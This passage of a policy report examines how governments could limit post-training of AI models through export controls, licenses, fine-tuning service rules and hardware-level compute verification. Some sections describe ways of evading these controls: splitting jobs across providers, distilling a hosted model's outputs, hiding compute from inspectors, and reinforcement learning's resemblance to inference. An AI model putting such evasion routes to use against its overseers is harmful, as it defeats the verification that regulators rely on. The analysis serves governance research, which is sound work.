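A legislature could, within constitutional limits, forbid people in its country to retrain downloaded models, but none of the laws above does so. US officials can use export controls without new legislation. These restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to people in other countries and to foreigners inside the United States. They are poorly suited to limiting post-training, because an American who retrains a downloaded model at home may not be exporting anything.

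Export controls also exclude "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations but explicitly excluded the weights of published models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, points out that open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen automatically qualified for the exclusion, and calls the rule largely symbolic. The threshold was also about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

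The exclusion makes some sense, because export controls work by keeping a technology away from particular people, which is impossible when anyone can download it. But it also means a company could have ended the control on its own model by publishing the weights. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that controls on open-source models would be porous anyway and could damage innovation and American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable way to release it.

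The exclusion covered only published weights. If a company retrained a public model and kept the new weights private, the exclusion would not have covered them. This limit could affect commercial products, but not people who share their modified models openly, as most hobbyists do.

### The June 2026 directive

The United States has much more power over models that a company keeps on its own computers than over published weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

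The legal basis for the directive was debatable. The weights of a hosted model never leave the company's computers, so it isn't obvious that anyone has exported the model. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had shown enormous power over frontier AI without any coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard.

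Commerce later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but the episode made some foreign users wary of American models. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Rio de Janeiro's city government responded by publishing an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A government that uses its power over hosted models may therefore increase demand for modified open-weight models, over which it has much less power. An outright ban on open-weight models would raise similar concerns about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) considers those concerns and whether anyone could implement such a ban.

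Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The June directive worked so quickly because one company held all the copies. The developer of an open-weight model also holds all the copies until its release, so a government that wanted to keep the weights from spreading would have to act by then. After that, the remaining chokepoints are what people need to use the weights, mainly chips and computing providers.

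Chips are the strongest of these for large training runs. A second Just Security article, from August 2026, argues that export controls still impose meaningful costs and delays on advanced chip manufacturing, but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that has spread around the world through open-weight releases and the communities that fine-tune them. Post-training is especially hard to limit this way because it can take so few chips. Export controls can keep a foreign company from buying 100,000 chips, but they are much less able to stop someone from getting 16, and they don't affect chips that people already own.

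### Are weights speech?

Any American limit on publishing or retraining weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether weights are speech.

The argument that the First Amendment protects published weights draws on lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s. The US government required a license to export encryption software and counted posting the source code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. But in *Junger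 v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The analogy is that researchers similarly share results by publishing weights, which others study and build on.

The case against is that weights differ from source code in ways that mattered to those courts. Programmers write source code and can read it, whereas a training program computes weights, and nobody can learn much by reading them. People mostly use weights to make a computer do something, so on this view a file of weights is more like a machine part than a publication.

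Courts could treat published weights as speech and still allow some restrictions on releasing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. If courts treated weights the same way, the outcome would depend on the danger and on how broad the rule was. A ban on releasing a model that had helped testers plan a biological attack would be much easier to defend than a ban on releasing any weights.

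A limit on training raises fewer free-speech problems than a limit on publishing. Running chips looks like conduct rather than speech, and a limit on FLOP applies regardless of what a model outputs. A developer could reply that a government can suppress a work by stopping people from making it. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2012, finding that the First Amendment protects making an audio recording as well as publishing it. Even so, the compute limits in the MIRI draft agreement would be easier to defend in court than its research limits. Article VIII and its enforcement measures would stop people from publishing and teaching certain methods, and scientific papers and lectures are clearly speech. Putting the limits in a treaty wouldn't avoid the problem, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

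Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, must go to court and prove that the film isn't legally protected. The court must then rule promptly. Licensing officials also need clear standards, which Rozenshtein found missing in June. These protections would slow a regulator trying to stop a release, and a court order that came a day after the release would be nearly useless. A licensing system would therefore have to require developers to apply well before they publish.

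Laws that only require disclosure can also raise free-speech questions, because they compel companies to publish information. Alston & Bird points out that California's law covers risk assessments and plans that companies have traditionally kept internal, which could make the law more vulnerable to a challenge.

### Licenses and acceptable-use policies

Developers who publish weights normally attach a license, which sets the conditions for copying, changing and sharing them. Some also publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. In principle, such terms could prohibit dangerous post-training without any new law.

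Few developers use licenses to restrict what people do with their models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found an explicit license for 85% of them but an acceptable-use policy for only 21%. About 61% had permissive open-source licenses, which let people do almost anything with the model. The most common were Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63).

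Chae and colleagues explain why even the existing policies often don't bind anyone:

- **The user may never have agreed.** An open-source license grants permission, so it doesn't depend on the user's consent. A use policy takes something away, so it needs consent or at least clear notice. US courts are generally skeptical of terms that users could find only by following a link, and many model pages don't mention a policy at all.
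- **The license may contradict the policy.** Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and leaves no room for restrictions on use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under this license but has also published a usage policy for them, which the model pages and license terms don't mention.
- **The developer may have no copyright to license.** Copyright requires a human author, so it may not cover weights that a training program computed. No court has settled this.

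If weights have no copyright, a developer can rely only on contract law, and a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who got the weights from a friend or an unofficial copy could ignore the terms. It is also unclear how far a license covers later models. Fine-tuned versions are the easiest case, but a model distilled from another model's answers contains none of the original weights. DeepSeek released its distilled versions of R1 under the MIT license, but they are also subject to the licenses of the Qwen and Llama models DeepSeek started from.

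Custom licenses avoid some of these problems. Meta's license for its Llama models includes the use policy in its terms, so a user who accepts the license also accepts the policy. About 18% of the 500 models have licenses like this. Chae and colleagues recommend new standard licenses for open-weight models and a "safety card" that records which other models a model came from and how its developer made it safe. If the card were reliable and also recorded training compute, it could help modifiers work out whether they have crossed the EU's one-third threshold.

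Enforcement would still be up to the developer. A regulator or private citizen generally can't sue over a breach of someone else's license, and the developer may have no commercial reason to sue. The developer would also have to find the breach, but usually has no practical way to monitor what people do with open-weight models. A lawsuit might work against a company that openly sells a modified model, but probably not against an anonymous user who never releases one.

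New terms also wouldn't help much with models that are already public. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable license, so a developer can't withdraw the permission it gave for a model released under that license, even if it attaches stricter terms to its next one.

European law gives developers a small incentive to leave retraining unrestricted. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, and it exempts their foreign developers from appointing an EU representative. A model qualifies only if its license lets anyone modify it freely. The European Commission allows proportionate safety terms that forbid use in especially risky areas, but it describes the right to modify as free of payment requirements "or other restrictions". A developer whose license prohibited large post-training runs would probably lose the exemption, and could rarely enforce the prohibition.

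## What can fine-tuning services see and refuse?

A fine-tuning service can enforce limits much more easily than a developer who has published weights under a license. Every job runs on the company's chips under a customer's account, so the company can measure the job, refuse it or stop it halfway. How much the company knows about a job's purpose depends on the design of the service. OpenAI holds the data, the grader and the finished model in its reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) service. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the grader stays on the customer's computer and the customer can download the trained weights. New rules could remove much of this difference in what the companies know, but a customer who dislikes the rules can go to another provider or train an open-weight model on other chips.

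### The market at the end of 2026

OpenAI offered RFT only on o4-mini, which it released in April 2025. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026, from organizations that had never run one. On July 2 it cut off organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027.

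RFT probably ended earlier. In August, OpenAI's page still listed o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reports that OpenAI switched off a group of older models that day, but doesn't mention o4-mini. By November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it had already been shut down. The other fine-tuned models won't last long either. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January deadline can use the result for little more than a week, because on January 14 OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and all models trained from it.

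There is no evidence that safety was OpenAI's motive for the shutdown. In an email to developers, OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). On OpenAI's forum, one developer suspected a shortage of chips (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*), and another thought OpenAI might be saving money (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*).

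Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, was doing the opposite. In February it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on the company's blog, mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens. In April, three weeks before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft let customers train o4-mini from 13 regions, with more to follow (Microsoft, 2026). This timing suggests that the two companies had not decided that RFT on o4-mini was dangerous.

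Several companies still sell reinforcement learning. In mid-2026 Microsoft offered it on o4-mini and, by invitation, on GPT-5. Amazon offers it through Bedrock, its service for running and adapting models. In February Amazon extended this service to open-weight models, starting with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (AWS, 2026).

Tinker offers a much wider choice of models. It started in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, including models from the Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek families, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. Sawers writes that Google and Anthropic models were also still open to some kinds of fine-tuning in May, but doesn't say whether these include RL.

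| Service | Base models for RL | Who writes the training loop | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, probably until October 2026 | OpenAI | Use of the model through OpenAI |
| Microsoft, mid-2026 | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation | Microsoft | Use of the model through Microsoft |
| Amazon Bedrock | Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b at launch | Amazon | Use of the model through Bedrock |
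| Tinker | Open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights | The customer | An adapter to download |
| Together AI | Open-weight models, including Qwen, GLM and Kimi | The customer | A model that the customer owns |

So the closed models have nearly left this market, and the services that remain mostly train models that anyone can download.

### OpenAI's design

In 2025 OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only to organizations whose identity it had verified. One member of each organization had to upload photos of an identity document and of their face.

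The customer uploads up to 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. OpenAI screens the files automatically when the job starts, and training can't begin until they pass. The customer builds a grader from permitted parts, such as an exact comparison with a reference answer, a short Python program, or another OpenAI model with written scoring instructions, and can combine several of these with a formula. OpenAI therefore holds everything that determines the score, and an employee or an inspector could read it.

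Microsoft's version works in much the same way. A Python grader can be at most 256 KB, has no network access and must finish within two minutes. But Microsoft is also testing graders that run on a customer's own server and return only a score, so the company could no longer read the scoring rules.

Customers can't change the training algorithm. They can choose how many times to go through the data, how much the model should explore and how long it should reason, but OpenAI's software controls the rest. A researcher therefore can't test a new RL algorithm on this kind of service.

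OpenAI records detailed measurements at every step. Its guide shows the record for step 10 of 20 in a real job. o4-mini wrote 501 answers averaging 3,376 tokens, the step took about 12 minutes, and the average score on the test examples was 0.675. Twenty such steps would produce about 34 million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o4-mini, but even if the model used 100 billion weights per token, the whole job would take about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the MIRI draft agreement's monitoring threshold.

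When training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, including self-harm, hate, violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. A customer who pauses a job to try out the half-trained model has to wait for the same screening. The tests cover only harmful content, so they don't measure whether the model has become better at programming, AI research or anything else that a research limit would cover.

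### Tinker's design

With Tinker, the customer writes an ordinary Python program that runs on a computer without AI chips and sends four main commands to Thinking Machines Lab's servers. The `sample` command makes the model generate text, `forward_backward` works out how the weights should change, `optim_step` changes them, and `save_state` stores the result. The service trains only adapters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* guide.

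In the earlier example of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 20, the customer's program requests eight answers from Tinker and checks them on the customer's own computer. It then sends the answers back, with an advantage of +1.73 for each of the two right ones and −0.58 for each of the six wrong ones, and requests an update. Thinking Machines Lab receives the text of the answers and those numbers, but not the code that checked for 210. The documentation for retrain, a training tool that can use Tinker, describes the same division, with the dataset and scoring kept local and only text generation and weight updates done remotely.

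The company could still turn the tokens back into readable text, and after thousands of scored answers it could often guess what the grader rewards. It could also test the adapter, since its servers store the saved versions. But it would have to infer a job's purpose from traffic, whereas OpenAI can read the grader.

Access is also easier. Thinking Machines Lab ended its waiting list in December 2025, and anyone can sign up (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). Under the *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers accept the agreement by clicking, and anyone signing up on behalf of an organization declares that they have the authority to do so. Business customers can get audit logs of their own staff's activity, so the company is able to keep such records.

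| Record | OpenAI's RFT | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An organization that OpenAI has verified | The account holder, as stated at sign-up |
| Data | Complete files before training | The text of each batch during training |
| Grader | Its code or written instructions | Only the numbers sent with each batch |
| Method | OpenAI's own algorithm | The order of commands, but not the customer's program |
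| Compute (FLOP) | Nearly exact | Nearly exact |
| Model's scores | Scores at each step, and the safety tests | None, unless the company tests the model |
| Power after training | Can switch the model off | None over a downloaded copy |

The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers what people do with its own Inkling models, including when customers train them through Tinker. The policy forbids work on weapons, malicious code, fraud and many other harms, as well as removing safeguards. It does not forbid making a model more capable, which is Tinker's purpose.

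### Compute from the bill

Tinker already counts almost everything that a regulator would need to calculate compute. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, explains that the service charges separately for tokens that the model reads, tokens that it generates and tokens that it trains on. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* page lists the same three charges for its own training service. For an adapter on a model with $P$ active weights, the total is roughly

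$$C \approx P \times (2\,T_{\text{in}} + 2\,T_{\text{out}} + 4\,T_{\text{train}}),$$

where each $T$ is the number of tokens of that kind. Training takes only 4 operations per weight because this is an adapter. Tinker's servers can reuse their earlier work on repeated input, so those tokens should count for very little.

A customer would have to spend about $140,000 on supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B through Tinker to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. This estimate uses the $0.44 per million tokens to which Tinker's training price was due to rise in July 2026, and $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per million tokens for a model with about 8 billion weights. The company has since cut its prices, so the figure is probably lower now, but it is still far above what most customers spend on a small model. In one demonstration, reported in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*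 (2026), the whole job cost $426.

### Six possible rules

A research limit could use all this information. The rules below are possibilities, not the terms of any existing law or treaty draft. An example job shows how they would work. A start-up wants to turn a Kimi model with 32 billion active weights into a better coding agent. It has 50,000 programming problems with automatic tests, and the model writes 16 answers to each, averaging 10,000 tokens. That makes 8 billion tokens to generate and train on, or about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the formula above. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to report this job.

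#### Licenses for providers

A government could require companies to have a license to train models for others. Most of the other rules depend on this requirement. It wouldn't stop the start-up's job, but it would give inspectors a company to question and a penalty the company would fear.

The burden would fall mainly on small providers. Together AI distributes xorl, a training server that accepts Tinker's commands, according to its *Client SDK Overview*, so anyone with suitable chips can set up a service like Tinker for colleagues or customers. A definition of "provider" strict enough to stop a commercial service from passing itself off as a research group would also include a university computing center that trains models for its own departments.

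#### Identity checks

OpenAI uses photographs of faces and documents to check identity, which shows that identity checks are practical. They would let a provider turn away someone another provider had banned, and they would keep one customer from opening five accounts to get five compute allowances. Companies could still use subsidiaries, so a provider would have to ask who owns the customer. Some people would lose access because they lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

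An identity check verifies the account holder, who may not be doing the work. In the $426 demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-4B, on its own. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes. The company says the trained model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%. A provider receiving the agent's commands would know whose account they came from, but the account holder might not know which methods the agent had tried.

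#### A running total of compute

The MIRI draft doesn't require providers to add a customer's runs together, but a provider could easily do so by keeping a total for each customer and base model. The provider would report the customer or stop the work when the total passed a threshold. If the start-up repeated its job every month, its seventh job would bring the total to about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and the provider would have to ask for approval.

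Microsoft already pauses an RFT job automatically when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume the job with no further limit on its cost. A research limit would need the same pause, with a regulator rather than the customer deciding whether the job resumes.

A total for each base model measures how much work a customer has done on that model. It would miss a customer who does moderate amounts of work on 30 different models and may be running a serious research program. A second total across all models would cover this case. Inspectors could also compare the sum of all customers' totals with the number of chips the provider runs. The comparison would be rough because RL leaves chips idle much of the time, but it could expose a provider that left large jobs out of its accounts.

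This is probably the easiest of the six rules to implement, and it reveals little about a customer's data. It would miss almost all small experiments. A ten-hour job on one chip takes about $10^{19}$ FLOP, so a student could run hundreds of them to develop a new algorithm and stay below $10^{22}$.

#### Approved methods only

On a service like OpenAI's or Amazon's, the provider controls the training algorithm, so a regulator would only have to approve the provider's software once. On Tinker, part of the algorithm is in the customer's own program, which Thinking Machines Lab, the provider, never receives. To apply this rule, the company would have to run its customers' programs on its own servers or accept only a short list of loss functions (the formulas that determine what training rewards).

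HPC-AI's *TrainingClient API Reference* describes a service with Tinker-style commands, one of which accepts only the standard loss function for supervised fine-tuning. Even under a restriction like this, customers can vary much of their training method. They can have the model write many answers, keep the correct ones and train on those, which achieves some of what RL does using only supervised fine-tuning. The restriction also wouldn't block new ways to choose or generate data.

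The rule would also remove much of what makes Tinker useful. Its first customers were AI researchers, and the company publishes "recipes" for new methods, written for people and coding agents. One recipe is based on a method by MIT researchers in which a model learns from its own answers with the help of expert examples. It raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If officials classed such methods as restricted research, the recipes would be a bigger problem than most of the jobs, because they make each new method available to every customer.

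#### Tests before delivery

OpenAI's safety checks are a working example of this rule. A research limit would need different tests, in subjects such as programming and AI research, and would need to compare the results with those of the best models people can already download. The start-up's model might well fail such a check, since the start-up begins with a strong open-weight model and trains it on code.

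Testing the finished model can also catch harmful training that automatic data screening misses because the individual examples look innocent. But a model may score poorly on the tests and still be dangerous at something they don't cover. Testing would also take time and compute, which matters more for a $426 job than for a $100,000 one.

It is hard to say when delivery happens on Tinker, because RL requires the model to answer questions throughout training and Tinker sends those answers to the customer's computer. The start-up could use the improved model for real programming work hours before the job ends. So a provider would have to test the model at regular intervals during training, as well as before any download.

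#### No downloads

If customers could use their models only through the provider, a government could have a model switched off months after training, as it can with a closed model. The provider could also monitor how people use it. Of the six rules, only this one allows any control over a model after training.

Customers would be unable to move a model to a cheaper host or run it on their own machines, and a hospital might not want to send patient records to an outside company. They would also depend on the provider to stay in business and keep offering the base model, which OpenAI's customers have just found they can't count on.

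The rule also wouldn't stop a customer from copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers and distilling them into another model. DeepSeek's distillation examples came to 4.3 billion tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* page lists text from Inkling at $4.05 per million tokens, so that much text would cost about $17,000. It would cost about $4,300 from Inkling 2 Small. A provider could notice a customer requesting that much text, but a busy commercial product would produce just as much.

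The table applies each rule to the start-up, first for a single job and then for a year of monthly jobs.

| Rule | One job | Twelve monthly jobs |
|---|---|---|
| License for the provider | Goes ahead | Go ahead, unless the provider loses its license |
| Identity check | The start-up proves who it is and who owns it | All twelve count toward one customer's record |
| Running total with a threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP | Reaches 15% of the threshold | Need approval from the seventh onward |
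| Approved methods | Goes ahead if the start-up uses standard RL and can show it | Each change of method may need approval |
| Tests before delivery | Could fail on programming | More likely to fail as the model improves |
| No downloads | The start-up uses the model through the provider | The provider can switch off every version |

A government that wanted to start with the rules that burden honest customers least would choose licenses, identity checks and the running total. Together they would catch large or repeated work by a known customer, but they wouldn't show whether a small job was an adaptation or an experiment. Only the more intrusive rules are meant to make that distinction.

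### Moving to another provider

A customer can avoid a running total by splitting work between providers. The start-up's twelve jobs take a total of $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If it gave six jobs to each of two providers, each provider would count $9.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and have nothing to report.

The software makes it easy to switch between services. Baseten's training service, Loops, uses nearly the same commands as Tinker and also lets customers download saved models. HPC-AI's and Together AI's commands are similar too. Amazon has also made switching easy for OpenAI's customers. Under the Bedrock instructions in AWS's *Access and security for open-weight models*, they keep OpenAI's software library and give it a new key and web address, though they still have to rewrite the grader as a small program that runs on Amazon's servers.

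Providers could close this gap by reporting to a shared register, where a regulator would add up each customer's compute. The register would need only a verified identity, the name of the base model and a FLOP figure, so companies wouldn't have to show each other their customers' data. It would also have to cover providers in other countries. A provider could also start every job from its own copy of the public weights, so that customers couldn't bring in a model partly trained elsewhere. But a customer could still download adapters from two providers and merge them.

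OpenAI's closure is a rough test of whether customers move when a provider turns them away, but so far there is little evidence. In *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks for an alternative after finding that reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini. In August 2026 Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, introduced its first in-house model, trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. 钛媒体's *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权* describes this as an attempt to become independent of OpenAI. The investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train Qwen3-235B to pick out relevant financial news. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* page reports that the trained model scores 84.7%, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about one-fourteenth of the cost per task.

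None of this shows that the closure caused anyone to move. Harvey and Bridgewater both had good reasons to choose an open-weight model anyway, and Amazon added its open-weight models three months before OpenAI's announcement. Many customers may have stopped fine-tuning altogether. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who thinks a few companies such as Cursor now train models more than ever while nearly everyone else works on prompts and tools. No provider has published figures that would show whether the closure made customers move or stop. The closure is also an imperfect comparison with a research limit, because people who wanted better performance could switch to a newer OpenAI model, while people under a research limit would have no such substitute from the same company.

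Customers refused by every service could still train open weights themselves, on chips they own or rent. Axios reported at Inkling's release that people can fine-tune it on Tinker or download the full weights. The retrain tool works with either Tinker or local chips, so the customer's program may need little change. For small models, switching from a service to their own or rented chips can save customers money. Huynh, writing for a company that rents out computing, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the chips alone. Refusals would hinder work more on the largest open-weight models, because those need at least a whole server and people who know how to run it.

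## Can inspectors detect post-training outside these services?

Inspectors with access to a declared data center could probably detect most large post-training runs there, although reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to recognize than other training. Companies that rent out chips can usually tell whether a customer is training a model, but few laws require them to check or report it. Small private clusters are the hardest to detect, and one with just sixteen H100s can hold even very large open-weight models.

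### Declared data centers

Article VII of the MIRI draft agreement would put every cluster above the 16-chip limit under continuous on-site verification. Inspectors could work in the building, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. The operator would declare what its chips are doing, and the agreement's technical body could rerun some of that work to check the declaration. The body could also require mechanisms on the chips, including a remote off switch. If these measures gave too little assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

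Scher and colleagues point to similar arrangements in nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. They think remote monitoring won't be enough at first, because today's chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner get around it. Checks could be less intrusive at military and intelligence data centers, which might make the agreement easier to sign, but rival governments will trust those data centers least.

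Power measurements are the best-tested of these methods. Updating a model's weights mostly means moving numbers in and out of memory, so a chip's power use dips briefly at each training step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 open-weight models in five-second samples. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a model without changing it) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it hadn't encountered. The training included both adapter training and full fine-tuning. When they disguised the training, adapter training was the hardest to detect, because updating an adapter takes so little time. The software detected 48–88% of it, and at least 98% once they added a second test for the update itself.

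Inspectors could instead record what approved work looks like on a chip and treat everything else as suspect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one chip with a very small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But its reliability depends on what the recording includes. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would at least know something was wrong. When the recording contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any warning. The method therefore suits a facility that is only allowed to run models better than one that is also allowed to fine-tune them, because the second facility's recording of approved work would have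 to include training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, consider using a single power meter for a whole data center, which in a large facility would be much less work than attaching a probe to every chip. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls roughly once a second. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would be about three false alarms a day, which Kimpson and colleagues reduce by combining evidence over longer periods. They had no measurements from a real data center, and permitted fine-tuning would set off the same alarm as a prohibited run.

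That last problem is serious for the MIRI draft, whose limits depend on how much compute a run takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power data put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide when trying to deceive inspectors. Power data can show that training is happening, but inspectors need the operator's records and a way to check them to find out whether a run has reached $10^{22}$ or $10^{23}$ FLOP.

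MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a check. The operator commits in advance to a record of what its chips compute, so that it can't rewrite the record later. Inspectors pick entries at random and recompute them on hardware they trust. If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors check 300, the chance that they find at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

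If only one entry in a thousand is false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same result.

An operator could still leave work out of the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking for this at the data center's connection to the outside world. Inspectors would store a timestamp and a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) for all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds conditions that make a false declaration harder to invent. One condition, which would also cover retrained open-weight models, is that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history.

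The technical body could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they normally exchange corrections to the weights at every step. For a model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is about 64 GB per step. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers sends out only about 40 KB of text each second. The body could therefore allow only slow links between small groups of chips, while keeping the fast connections within each group that large models need to run. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on whether such limits can block training while allowing inference. Scher and colleagues restrict their claim about this difference in bandwidth to the algorithms of 2025.

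### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognize

These methods mostly rely on a difference between training a model and using it. RL blurs that difference because the model generates its answers with the same software that companies use to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies put generation at about 70%, 85% or more than 90% of the time for each training step. In the paper's own measurements, generation took 49%, or 58% with longer answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also finds that RL spends most of its time generating answers. An inspector who checks a random chip at a random moment will therefore often find it doing something that looks like answering a customer's question.

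None of the power studies above tested RL. Kimpson's results are encouraging for RL runs in which the same chips alternate between generating and training, because some of the hidden training in that study lasted only about five seconds at a time. Inspectors using the facility-wide meter would look for a cycle of about one second, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero run averaged 69 seconds per step, so they may need another test for RL.

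Many developers also put generation and training on separate chips so that neither has to wait for the other. Gholipour and colleagues list more than ten systems that let the two overlap, and another that borrows idle chips from an ordinary customer-facing service. As a result, some of the chips in an RL run do no training. They receive new weights and send back text, but don't exchange corrections to the weights. For this reason, the Alignment Forum post *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training* argues that limits on communication might not slow RL much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more broadly that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

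Someone still has to compute the updates, which by the standard formula account for three-quarters of the operations in RL, so a large run would need many chips doing recognizable training. The share can be much smaller in practice, for example when a developer discards many of the model's answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of training to inference compute of about 1:4, which would put the updates' share at about a fifth.

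The new weights also have to reach the chips that generate the answers. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each. Sending them takes about three and a half minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second, and an hour and a half over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The Alignment Forum post also makes this point, and it's a good one for full retraining of a large model, but it is getting weaker. Less than 2% of the weights change at each step, and one method that Gholipour and colleagues describe uses this to make the transfer about seven times as fast. Adapters are even smaller, so a bandwidth limit designed around full sets of weights would hinder adapter training much less.

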